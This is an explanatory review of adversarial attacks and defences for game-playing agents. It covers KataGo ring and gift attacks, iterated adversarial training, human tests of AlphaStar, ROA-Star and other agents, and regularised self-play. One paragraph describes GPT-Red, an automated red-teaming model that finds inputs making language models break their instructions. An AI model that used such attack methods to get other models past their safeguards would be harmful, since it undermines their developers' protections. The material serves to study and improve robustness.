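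The May 2024 network is the last one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. According to *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, it was still the strongest KataGo network of its size in August 2024. KataGo also began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024, but the researchers didn't attack these because their attack software would have needed changes to run them.

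### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training used positions that people had chosen, and they made up a tiny share of its games. Tseng and colleagues therefore built a defence that gives the attacker a much larger role. They started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring attacker, and then repeated two steps nine times:

1. The defender trains further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
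2. The attacker trains further against a frozen copy of the new defender.

The self-play games were meant to preserve the defender's general strength, and the researchers chose their share after preliminary experiments. The defender still became weaker, and its final version lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it had started from when both used 4,096 search visits.

The defence worked against the attackers it had practised with. In each round, the defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. It also kept beating earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. But it rarely won 100% of games, even though the attackers play badly apart from their one trick, and it remained vulnerable when it searched only a few positions.

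New attackers still beat it. The ninth attacker had trained against the final defender, which never got a chance to respond. Tseng and colleagues also trained two validation attackers that had never seen the defenders from the first eight rounds. The results against the final defender were:

| Attacker | Starting point | Share of defender's compute | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits |
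|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth in the series | The eighth attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Validation attacker 1 | Early attacker, before it learned the ring | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Validation attacker 2 | Original ring attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |

All three attackers learned ring attacks. The one that started without the ring strategy found an elongated version of it, leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture. The defender could save the ring by capturing any of these stones, but it plays elsewhere and loses the ring. The other validation attacker begins its games by passing several times.

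The defence improved the defender's results when it searched more. Once the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network with little search, it quickly learned to beat it with much more. The two validation attackers stopped improving against the defended network with win rates of 5% or less at 4,096 visits. At low visits, however, the defended network was no harder to beat. The first validation attacker was winning over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had reached that rate against the undefended network.

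The ninth attacker is the most worrying result because it still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It built on a long series of predecessors, and 26% of the defender's compute is a substantial amount. But the defender's total includes the compute for the first eight attackers as well as KataGo's original training, so most of that series is counted on the defender's side too.

### A different kind of network

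KataGo's developer suggested that the ring weakness might come from its network's design. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches and passes information between neighbouring patches layer by layer. It may learn a local method for determining whether a group of stones is safe that may fail for a large group that closes in a ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might not have this problem.

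Tseng and colleagues trained the first professional-strength Go program to use a transformer, from scratch by self-play. They estimate that it plays as well as the best humans when it examines 32,768 positions, or "visits", per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. A fine-tuned ring attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

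The attacker's full training history used more compute than the transformer's training, 2,632 GPU-days compared with 563, an advantage it lacked against KataGo. The fine-tuning alone took about 409 GPU-days, less than the transformer's training. Unlike the other two defences, the transformer had no practice against ring attacks, so this tests the network design and not training against exploiters. The result makes convolution an unlikely explanation for the weakness, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would do better.

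### Why the weakness keeps coming back

Since convolution is largely ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, in which a program only meets opponents that share its blind spots. This could explain why the weakness exists, but not why thousands of later examples of rings failed to remove it. Three further explanations address that failure.

The networks generalise poorly from one ring to another and seem to learn each version almost separately. In the nine-round series, the attackers changed the size and position of the ring, and especially the group of their own stones inside it. The second attacker built a very large inside group, and the ninth built an almost minimal one. People barely notice these differences, because the defence is always to capture the inside group before the attacker captures the ring. An amateur can do this virtually every time.

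The attacks also lack variety. Each attacker in the series started from the previous one, so training could adjust an existing ring strategy and put little pressure on the attacker to find a different one. TStarBot-X's evolutionary exploiters had a similar problem. AlphaStar's league limited it by resetting its exploiters. Restarting from an early attacker produced the gift attack in one case and another ring attack in the other, so a new starting point helps only sometimes.

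These two explanations call for different remedies. If the attackers are too similar, a wider range should help. But a defender that trains against nine kinds of ring and loses to a tenth has failed to generalize even within one type of attack, and adding more types would not obviously fix that. Tseng and colleagues recommend working on both problems, by finding more efficient ways to train varied attackers and by making the defender learn more from each one.

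The remaining explanation is the amount of compute needed to train attackers. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times the 282 GPU-days for the defenders, so it was the bottleneck. In the middle rounds, the researchers had to stop training several attackers while they were still weak, and they doubt that a defender learns much from training against a weak attacker.

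### Does the cost favour the attacker or the defender?

Tseng and colleagues read their results as a sign that attackers have the advantage. No defence withstood a new attacker, and most attackers used a small fraction of the defender's compute. The results also support a more hopeful reading. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and each new attack took far more than the repair that followed it. An average round of the series took about 31 GPU-days for the defender and about 570 for the attacker.

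How much protection this training gives depends on whether the defender can keep learning after release. Suppose a company runs a Go program as an online service, notices a new ring attack, and retrains the program within a few days. The attacker then has to use hundreds of GPU-days for each short period of success. A company that sells a finished program can't retrain it after release, so it has to find the attacks itself beforehand. It pays to train both the defender and the attackers, and 95% of that money goes to the attackers. Even then, someone who buys a single copy can freeze it, train one more attacker against it, and win for as long as the program stays in use. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update the program while an attacker is learning to exploit it, but they did not test any.

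The factor of 18 also depends on how the attacker is trained. The fourth-round attacker took 1,195 GPU-days to train, and the researchers believe that a better choice of training opponents could have saved 420 of them. Starting from a published attack also reduces the compute needed. The attacker that beat the May 2024 KataGo network needed 293 GPU-days because it started from an existing ring attacker, whereas training that ring attacker from scratch had taken 2,223.

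#### What PSRO might change

Tseng and colleagues say that PSRO might discover attacks like the ring and train them away, as might DeepNash, which learned to play the board game Stratego by approximating an equilibrium. They tried neither. Their nine-round procedure resembles PSRO in that it trains a response to a frozen opponent and then a response to that response. But it sets the share of training games by hand, always uses the latest attacker, and produces one network. With PSRO, an attacker would face a mixture of defenders.

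A mixture that picked one of the nine defenders at random for each match would still have lost to the ninth attacker, which beat all nine even when they searched heavily. A full PSRO run might produce defenders that differ more from one another, but it would need a new attacker for every round. If each attacker took the average amount of compute in this series, 50 rounds would take about 28,000 GPU-days for the attackers alone, more than the 21,681 that went into the 2022 KataGo network.

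Evidence from smaller games gives no reason to expect complete protection. In Ding's fighting-game experiments, a newly trained exploiter could still beat agents produced by league training and PSRO. Those games take little enough compute that researchers can run all the methods side by side, which would be hard at KataGo's scale.

### Searching for bad positions instead of bad opponents

An attacker has to find a weakness and steer the game towards it, but a tester who controls the starting position only has to find the weakness. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) presents MADRID, a method that tests agents from chosen starting positions, and applies it to TiZero, a program that plays simulated eleven-a-side football. TiZero had learned from scratch by self-play, with a hand-made series of training tasks and extra rewards.

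MADRID looks for situations in which TiZero does worse than a reference policy would. It measures this by regret, the gap between their results from the same position. Regret is high, for example, when the reference policy usually scores from a position and TiZero usually doesn't.

The search stores positions in a grid, with one cell for each combination of ball location and reference policy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a version that divides the pitch into 160 zones, so with ten reference policies the grid would hold up to 1,600 positions. In each round, the program takes a stored position, changes it slightly, and measures the regret relative to the reference policy. If the regret is higher than that of the position already in the same cell, the new position replaces it. The grid therefore collects mistakes from all over the pitch instead of many copies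 of the worst one. One of Samvelyan's examples is a position in which offside causes TiZero trouble.

The grid addresses the shortage of variety that Tseng and colleagues ran into, because it forces the search to look everywhere, but only along the dimensions the designers chose. Two different mistakes with the ball in the same place compete for one slot if they involve the same reference policy. MADRID would also miss a weakness that every reference policy shares, because it produces no regret. The ring weakness in Go could be an example if all the reference policies came from self-play, since several strong Go programs turned out to have it.

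MADRID finds positions that an agent plays badly, but it doesn't fix the weakness. A developer might train the agent by starting some self-play games from those positions, as in KataGo's ring training. The protection would probably be limited, since KataGo learned to handle the positions in its training and then lost to new versions of the same idea.

### Training an attacker against varied defenders

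Varied opponents can help train the attacker too. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI describe a model trained to find inputs that make other language models break their instructions, so that developers can use those inputs in safety training. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders that were robust in different ways, it learned to look for each one's weakness, and attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the others. In a smaller experiment, defenders that trained against a learning attacker also became more robust on held-out tests than those that faced a frozen one. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and in one exercise GPT-Red succeeded against that model in fewer than 4% of attempts. GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5,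 so this result is closer to KataGo beating the original ring attacker than to a test against a newly trained one. However, GPT-Red can try an attack and revise it before submitting it. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

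## How much of what human opponents can do is covered?

People bring ideas from outside an agent's training run, and how many of those ideas a test brings out depends on its design. Players need to know which agent they face, and to play it often enough, before they can look for a strategy that works against it in particular. The main tests differ a great deal in this respect:

| Test | Amount of play | Did the players know their opponent? | Could they learn from earlier games against it? |
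|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar on the public online service | 30 games per race for the final version | Only that they might meet it | Hardly |
| AlphaStar's exhibition matches | Two series of five games and one later game | Yes | A little |
| ROA-Star against three professionals | 20 games each | Yes | Yes, with replays and a week's break |
| Capture-the-flag agents against two professional testers | Twelve hours | Yes | Yes |

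### Anonymous games

AlphaStar's rating above 99.8% of ranked players comes from 90 games, 30 with each race. The online service chose the opponents and the maps. Every opponent had agreed to take part, but AlphaStar played anonymously. Vinyals and colleagues had already tested a version with 27 days of training. They stopped that test after 50 games, while the agent's rating was still rising, because it was no longer anonymous. They spread the final version's games over several accounts, partly to keep it from being recognised.

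These precautions make the rating a good measure of average strength. Its formula treats each result as independent, which would be wrong if opponents studied earlier games and came back with a plan. The paper's caveat that the conditions "do not directly measure" exploitation under repeated play applies for the same reason.

Thirty games is also a small sample of human play. Suppose one opponent in a hundred uses a strategy that always beats the agent. The agent has a 26% chance of meeting that strategy in 30 games, and a single loss to it would hardly change the agent's rating.

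OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, has a similar record. Vinyals and colleagues credit it with beating a professional team and 99.4% of online players. This figure doesn't show whether the human wins came from many players who each won once or from a few who found a trick and kept using it. The second would be a much worse sign, because the trick would keep working. OpenAI Five also played under simplified rules, with only some of the game's characters, so it never faced part of what people can do in the full game.

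### The prototype's loss and the cannon rush

In December 2018, before the online test, an earlier version of AlphaStar won all five of its games against each of two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch. It could see more of the map at once than a human player can, and it had looser limits on how quickly it could act. It played only one race on one map, and TLO was not playing his usual race.

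A prototype with a human-like camera view then lost a further game to MaNa. The loss could be due to what MaNa had learned or to the change in the agent, since Vinyals and colleagues found that the camera view reduces performance. One game is too few to tell the two explanations apart.

Huang and colleagues claim that AlphaStar proved fragile against uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. Their evidence, given in two footnotes, comes from watching the replays that DeepMind published of AlphaStar's online games. They don't say how many games it lost, and they were presenting a system designed to fix this weakness. Still, the replays are public, so others can check the claim.

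If the claim is right, the losses matter even though there were few of them, because they show that the league did not fully prepare AlphaStar for ordinary human play. The opponents did not know that they were facing AlphaStar, so they probably chose the cannon rush because it is a known strategy that sometimes beats people.

### Professionals who could study the agent

Huang and colleagues gave human players a better chance to adapt. They invited three professionals who specialise in Protoss, known as Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, to play 20 games each against ROA-Star. A ranking site placed them 19th, 25th and 39th among Protoss professionals. Each played ten games in one session and ten more a week later, with three minutes between games and a longer break after every five. During the breaks they could watch replays of their games against the agent, and the researchers encouraged them to try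 different methods to find a weakness.

Each player could choose between a flat fee of 100 yuan per game and a variable fee that paid 150 yuan for a win and 50 for a loss. Cyan took the flat fee, and the other two took the variable one. The variable fee rewards winning, but it also makes it more expensive to try an untested idea. Cyan won two games fewer than the others, which is too small a difference to tell whether the fee mattered.

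A fourth professional, herO, ranked second among Protoss players, played two best-of-three matches, with $100 for each match he won. The results were:

| Opponent | ROA-Star's wins | ROA-Star's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Jieshi | 10 | 10 |
| Cyan | 12 | 8 |
| MacSed | 10 | 10 |
| herO | 3 | 2 |

ROA-Star won 35 of 65 games, or 54%. With so few games, this is consistent with the agent and the professionals being equally strong. The results support the claim that ROA-Star can compete with some of the best players in one match-up on one map, but not Huang and colleagues' claim that it is superhuman.

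The order of the results is more informative than the total. ROA-Star started ahead of all three long-series opponents, and its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Huang and colleagues report that it won best-of-three and best-of-five matches against each of them. If those were the opening games, ROA-Star won at least three of the first five against each opponent. Its series against Jieshi and MacSed ended 10–10, so each of them would have won at least eight of the other fifteen games. Nobody knows where the win rate would have settled after a hundred games.

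Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals did not find a strategy that could beat the agent continuously. That is a fair description of the 20 games and a better result than AlphaStar's online test could have produced, but the professionals were still improving when the test ended.

### Twelve hours against the same pair

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of agents that had learned to play capture the flag in Quake III Arena in a population of 30. The first was a large tournament that mixed agents, people and scripted programs as teammates and opponents, on maps that none of them had seen. A pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of people. A human player beat two agents only when teamed with a third agent, and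 such a team had a 5% chance of winning.

In the second test, two professional games testers, who could talk to each other throughout, played continuously against one fixed pair of agents. After twelve hours of practice, the testers won 25% of games and drew 6.3%, so the agents won about 69%.

The 25% shows that people could sometimes beat these agents after practising, but not how much the practice helped, because the tournament players were different people with different partners. Twelve hours also allows at most about 140 five-minute games, while the agents had trained for hundreds of thousands.

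People may also have failed for reasons unrelated to coverage. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people, and hit with 80% of their tagging shots, compared with 48%. A tester could have noticed a weakness but been too slow to use it. When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often but still more often than people did, so accuracy explains only part of their advantage.

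The speed advantage affects how to interpret the test, because an agent with faster reactions can survive situations it handles badly if its opponents can't punish the mistake in time. This protects an agent that will only ever play against people, but the protection would disappear if the opponent were another program or if a later version of the agent had to play with slower reactions.

### Trained exploiters and people against the same agents

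*FightLadder* comes closest to a direct comparison between the two kinds of test, because it tests the same agents against both trained exploiters and people. The agents played Street Fighter II from the screen image, with Ryu on both sides. Each training method started from a network that had learned to fight the game's own computer player at its hardest setting. The researchers then froze the highest-rated agent from each method and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving.

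The table gives the new opponent's win rate, averaged over three runs, against agents that played on the left and on the right of the screen:

| How the agent trained | Exploiter's win rate, agent on the left | Exploiter's win rate, agent on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Only against the computer player | 99% | 99% |
| Two agents learning against each other | 96% | 91% |
| The same, with one agent learning faster | 96% | 90% |
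| Fictitious self-play | 100% | 95% |
| PSRO | 97% | 88% |
| League | 94% | 94% |

The exploiter won slightly less often against agents trained with league training or PSRO than against agents trained only against the computer player. Neither method was clearly better than letting two agents learn against each other, which used less than a tenth of the league's training steps. Win rates for the same method varied by up to five percentage points between runs. In every case, the exploiter won at least almost 90% of games.

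People then also tried to beat the agents. The agents had some defence, such as blocking attacks, but a simple strategy of staying in a defensive posture and using low kicks at the right moment still defeated them "rather consistently". Finding this strategy does not take a long search, and anyone who has played a fighting game might try it.

The strategy's simplicity is the most troubling part of the result, because an agent will meet simple human strategies first. Agents trained with population methods for hundreds of millions of steps against varied opponents still could not reliably counter it. A high rating did not help either. An agent trained with the same learning algorithm could finish the single-player game, beating all twelve computer-controlled characters, in more than 60% of attempts, a higher rate than people with hours of practice achieved.

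The human result is described without win rates for each training method, so it doesn't show whether league training made the agents harder for people to beat. The agents were also not very strong. The computer player's hardest setting had a higher Elo rating than all but the best few of them, and on the right-hand side it was rated above every agent from every method. A person beating these agents with low kicks is therefore weaker evidence of a coverage problem than a person beating a superhuman agent would be.

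### Finding an exploit and carrying it out

Winning through a weakness requires finding it and then using it in a real game. The people who beat the fighting-game agents did both, but in Go a machine found the weakness and a person used it.

Many strong players had practised with KataGo for years without noticing its trouble with rings. David Wu, KataGo's developer, gives a likely reason in the discussion under the early 2023 blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and is usually news among Go commentators. People therefore had little reason to build one on purpose. A network trained on human games, as AlphaStar was, would also have had very few examples to learn from, so imitation would probably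 not have covered this strategy.

People had found other weaknesses in Go programs without training an attacker. A member of the team behind the ring attack lists several in the same discussion. Some players looked for a game that a program had lost and replayed its key moves. Programs also used to misplay one complicated opening sequence and a basic capturing pattern called a ladder, until developers trained them on those cases. As far as the team knew, the ring attack was different because it did not depend on repeating particular moves and consistently beat top programs that searched heavily.

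Once the attacker had found the ring strategy, a person could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, who belonged to the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. According to the post, he had been a 6-dan amateur when he competed, roughly the level of an international master in chess. FAR AI's *Human games*, a page of game records from the research organisation that hosts the project, lists these results:

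| Program | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, a network trained for a tournament | 100,000 | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 | Won the published game |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 | Won 6 of 9 |
| JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on the KGS server | As set by its operator | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005, starting with nine extra stones | As set by its operator | Won the published game |

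Pelrine captured the ring even in the one game he lost to JBXKata005, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. A nine-stone handicap, in which the weaker side starts with nine stones on the board, is normally for games between a beginner and an expert. A top professional with that advantage would practically never lose to anyone. A reliable exploit produces results like 14 wins in 15 games, and none of ROA-Star's opponents had a record anywhere near that.

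Pelrine also did much better against Leela Zero than the machine attacker had, probably because he could adjust to what the program played. He had learned a general idea that he could apply to any program with the same weakness.

The blog post turns the attacker's method, which takes only a few sentences to explain, into a recipe for people. It advises players to start filling the ring's liberties even if counting suggests that the program will win the race, because the program will often play elsewhere. A Go teacher would normally advise against starting a race that looks lost on the count. The recipe requires solid basic skills, and the post warns most readers that they probably couldn't carry it out themselves, but a player doesn't need to be better at Go than the program to use it.

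A member of the team reports that a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo in the same way, again with a nine-stone handicap.

### Carrying out attacks on a defended program

The first wins came against programs with little or no special training against rings. Pelrine later tried three newer attacks on the December 2023 KataGo network, which had trained on ring positions for a year. *Positional adversarial training* describes his games, which he played between March and July 2024:

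| Attack that Pelrine copied | KataGo's visits per move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gift attack | 1 | Won, after some failed attempts |
| Gift attack | 256 and 512 | Several attempts, all failed |
| Ring attack retrained against this network | 512 | Won, after more than 20 attempts |
| Larger ring, from the attack on the May 2024 network | 4,096 | Won on the third attempt |

The gift attack exploits a weakness that a machine can reach but a person mostly can't. Pelrine could set up the right shapes, and in the game he won he prepared three places for KataGo to give away two stones. He also had to keep the score close, because a gift doesn't help if KataGo remains far ahead. When KataGo used 256 or 512 visits, he again built the shapes and kept the rest of the board stable, but KataGo never gave away the stones.

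The researchers suspect that the attack requires move values across the board to be balanced. If KataGo rated a move elsewhere much higher, it would not make the gift, and if it searched the local area too closely, the search would reveal what happens next. More visits narrow this margin. The machine attacker could still find the balance in most games at 512 visits, but a person has no obvious way to judge it.

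KataGo therefore needed less search to resist a person than to resist the attacking program. The weakness remained in the network, but exploiting it required a precision that Pelrine could not learn from studying the program's games.

The retrained ring attack was also hard to copy. Pelrine had to build a particular arrangement of stones inside the ring and then capture the ring, and in his failed attempts KataGo defended it at the last moment. Near the end of the game he won, he created a diversion by threatening to cut off a few stones at the tail of the ring, a natural and valuable move that also removed one of the ring's liberties. KataGo had a last chance to save the whole ring by capturing some of the stones inside it, but played elsewhere. The same kind of distraction works against human players.

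The larger ring was much easier, although the machine had developed it against a newer and stronger network. Pelrine won after only two failed attempts, with KataGo searching eight times as many positions as in the previous win. He added features that had helped earlier attacks, such as giving the groups around the ring plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to search further ahead to find the capture. The researchers think people could succeed with KataGo searching even more positions.

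An attack that took more computation to find is not necessarily harder for people to use. Retraining the attacker produced a version that people could use more easily than the previous one. To compare the attacks, Pelrine played all these games against the December 2023 network, so his win doesn't show that people can beat the May 2024 network.

### Does a machine-found exploit count as human adaptation?

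The blog post's full title claims that strong human players beat the strongest AIs, and readers disagreed about whether that was fair. The most direct objection was that people had only carried out a strategy discovered by a training run much like KataGo's own, which used a substantial fraction of KataGo's training compute. On this view, the result shows that one program can find another's weakness, and a person who copies the winning method adds little.

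The reply compared the attack with ordinary preparation. A chess player about to face Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would study his games with a computer and play any surprising move it found, and nobody would say that the computer had won the game. The same goes for a line from a friend or a book. In this view, players win by knowing things that their opponents don't, and it doesn't matter where they learned them.

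The objector then proposed a harder case, in which someone runs millions of training games against a perfect simulation of Carlsen to find a flaw in his play. The objector doubted that this person would really have beaten Carlsen, and argued that at some point the win would be entirely due to the engine. The defender of the title answered that a person can't memorise millions of positions, so the machine has to supply something compact enough to understand, and the player has to apply it to positions the machine never showed them. People call such things tactics or insights when a human coach supplies them.

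Even the defender accepted that a machine should not be said to have beaten Carlsen at chess if it won by finding two absurd opening moves that made him fall ill and play at random. On this account, using the exploit must still take skill at the game. Pelrine's games meet that condition, because he had to build the ring, keep the score close and time the capture. He failed more than 20 times at one version before he managed it.

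The comparison with Carlsen also leaves out how people adapt. A champion who lost to a prepared opening would change his play before the next game, and another reader suspected that he would already have an answer. A frozen program keeps making the same mistake until someone retrains it, so a single discovery, whoever makes it, can be far more useful against a program than against a person.

Coverage depends more on who the agent's opponents are and what they have access to than on who gets credit for finding a strategy. Opponents who can read about the agent's weaknesses can use strategies that machines have found, but a test in which people had to find everything themselves would have missed the ring until someone thought of building one.

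Access to the agent matters just as much. Anyone can download KataGo, so the researchers could train an attacker against it for as long as they could pay for the computation. The professionals who faced ROA-Star had 20 games each and some replays, and no trained attacker had searched for weaknesses for them. Their even results show how well ROA-Star holds up against people working alone, but not what the same professionals could do after studying an attacker's games for a few weeks, as Pelrine did.

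## When is a population worth its cost?

Most of the training in a league goes to agents that nobody will use afterwards. Nine of AlphaStar's twelve agents were exploiters, and in the nine-round defence of KataGo, the attackers took 18 times as much computation as the defenders. PSRO also trains many policies to produce one mixture. Some researchers now argue that in many games, a single agent can become just as hard to exploit through well-tuned self-play, which would make much of this training unnecessary.

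### Exact exploitability in five games

Policy-gradient methods adjust a network's action probabilities directly, making actions that led to better results more likely. The best known, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), also limits how far each update can move the policy. Researchers had largely dismissed such methods for games with hidden information because plain self-play tends to cycle there, and papers on other methods usually included PPO only as a weak baseline. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that these methods had done badly because they were poorly tuned. The settings that work in these games reward randomness more strongly than is usual in single-agent problems, so earlier researchers may never have tried them.

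A fair test needed games large enough to be hard to learn and small enough for exact exploitability. The team wrote fast calculations for five two-player games:

- In Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making higher and higher claims about all four.
- In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, both on nine cells, the players can't see each other's moves. A player wins Hex by connecting two opposite edges of the board.
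- In the "abrupt" versions of these two games, a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn instead of choosing again.

Each game has between 6 and 27 million situations that the players can tell apart, and the exact calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings of each of seven algorithms in every game, then reran the best five with ten new random seeds so that a lucky first run could not decide the result. This came to about 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

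| Algorithm | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, PPG, MMD | Policy gradient | Lowest exploitability overall, and roughly equal to one another |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Fictitious play | Close to the policy gradients in a few cases, usually worse |
| R-NaD, the algorithm behind the Stratego program DeepNash | Regularised policy gradient | Close in a few cases, usually worse |
| PSRO | Double oracle | Poor in three games, and found an equilibrium of Dark Hex in some runs |
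| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | Uncompetitive in all five games |

Matches between the best policies from each method gave a similar order.

PSRO's occasional success in Dark Hex fits the weakness described earlier. The first player in that game can force a win, so a single policy is enough, whereas the three games where PSRO did poorly have no forced win and may need careful randomisation. The limit of 10 million steps also hurts PSRO, which has to divide them among many policies. With 20 rounds and a separate response for each of the two players, each response would get only 250,000 steps.

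Rudolph and colleagues say that their results support their hypothesis but do not establish it. Four of the five games are similar, and the team tested only the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, not the dozens of variants. Preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps. The policy-gradient methods also had an advantage, because the team began tuning them from a randomness setting already known to work in such games, while the other algorithms mostly began from the defaults in their code. I think the results are good evidence that plain PSRO is a poor choice on a small budget, and weaker evidence about how it performs on a large one.

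### How regularisation stops the cycling

Regularisation adds a penalty for moving away from some reference policy. In MMD (magnetic mirror descent), the next policy in each situation is

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[q(a)] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t).$$

Here $q(a)$ is the expected result of action $a$, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second term pulls the policy towards a reference $\rho$, such as choosing at random, with strength $\alpha$. The third term keeps the policy close to the current one, $\pi_t$, and a larger $\eta$ allows larger steps. PPO's bonus for randomness and its limit on the size of updates are rough equivalents of these two penalties.

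Matching pennies shows why it helps to penalize a policy for moving away from a reference policy. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match, while the second wins if they differ. Under plain self-play, their strategies cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A penalty that grows with distance from the reference damps the cycling, and the players settle between the reference and the equilibrium.

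That point is not yet the equilibrium. DeepNash, which Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gets closer by moving the reference. Its algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards so that a player loses a little for choosing an action more often than the reference policy does, and gains a little when the opponent does so.
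2. Let the agent learn by self-play under these rewards until its policy settles.
3. Make the settled policy the new reference.

In the paper's example, both players start with a reference policy that shows heads 99.9% of the time. The paper gives the result of the first round, and repeating the calculation gives the next two:

| After round | First player shows heads | Second player shows heads |
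|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 26% |
| 2 | 47% | 39% |
| 3 | 48% | 50% |

An opponent could win 0.79 per game from the first player's policy after round 1, but only about 0.05 after round 3. Unlike in fictitious play, the newest policy itself approaches equilibrium, so the program needs only its latest reference policies and doesn't have to store a population or compute an average.

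The proof that this process reaches an equilibrium assumes exact calculation, which a neural network can't do. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved a related result for a policy-gradient method in self-play. They showed that the best version reached during training approaches the equilibrium of the game with the penalty included, but that version may not be the last.

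### Two programs for Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag without knowing which enemy piece is which. Perolat and colleagues judged that estimating best responses during training would take too much computation in a game this large, which ruled out methods that minimise exploitability directly. Their program, DeepNash, learned by regularised self-play alone. On the online platform Gravon, it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people and reached third place in the rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs.

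Vincent de Boer, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, looked for flaws in successive versions of DeepNash, and the team used what he found to improve it. One flaw was that the network gave every legal move at least a tiny probability, so an opponent who kept making harmless waiting moves would eventually profit from a blunder. The team trained the agent further with very small probabilities set to zero.

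Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, question DeepNash's results against human players. By 2022, most strong players had left Gravon, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness to exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. The critics built a rival program, Ataraxos, but their objections resemble those against AlphaStar's anonymous games.

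Ataraxos also learns by regularised self-play. It starts with a strong penalty and large updates and reduces both during training. Sokota and colleagues found that reducing the penalty too quickly made the agent improve rapidly at first, but then it lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. Before each move, the finished program uses a second network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations, and adjusts its policy slightly.

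The main test of Ataraxos was a 20-game series over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, had time to prepare between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces per player, Niemeijer played 50 games against the program without search and lost 26 to 21, with 3 draws. He then played 50 against the version with search, which arranges its pieces in the same way, and lost 31 to 14, with 5 draws. These matches tested Ataraxos against a human more rigorously than ROA-Star was tested, although the change of version makes it hard to tell how much Niemeijer learned.

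Neither paper's evaluation section reports testing the finished agent against an opponent trained to exploit it. The results show that a very strong human player could not find a reliable exploit in dozens of games, but KataGo would probably have passed the same test before anyone trained an attacker against it.

One of the search experiments suggests that Ataraxos may also depend on how its opponents play. The search assumes the opponent plays like Ataraxos. When the search had no penalty for moving away from the trained policy, the program's Elo rating against a range of settings fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it had without search. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search had overfitted to quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

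### Self-play without any past opponents

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) ask whether a large game needs a pool of opponents. In Generals.io, two players expand their territory on a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The agent trained only against its current version, without human games, past versions or exploiters, and was rewarded only for winning or losing.

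It ranked first in all ten weekly tables during a two-month trial on the public ladder. It beat the player whom the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, and another top player by 32 to 18. The network did not change during these games, so the first player had far more chances to find a weakness than ROA-Star's opponents did. The totals don't show whether the human players won more often as they played more games.

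The version of the agent that plays on the ladder averages the network's weights over roughly the last thousand training iterations. Straka and colleagues suggest that this preserves replies to opponents that the current network no longer meets. From 4,000 iterations onwards, the averaged network was on average 65 Elo points stronger than the latest one, and the averaging took almost no extra computation. But averaging weights isn't the same as mixing policies, and it hasn't been proven to make an agent harder to exploit.

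### What these results leave out

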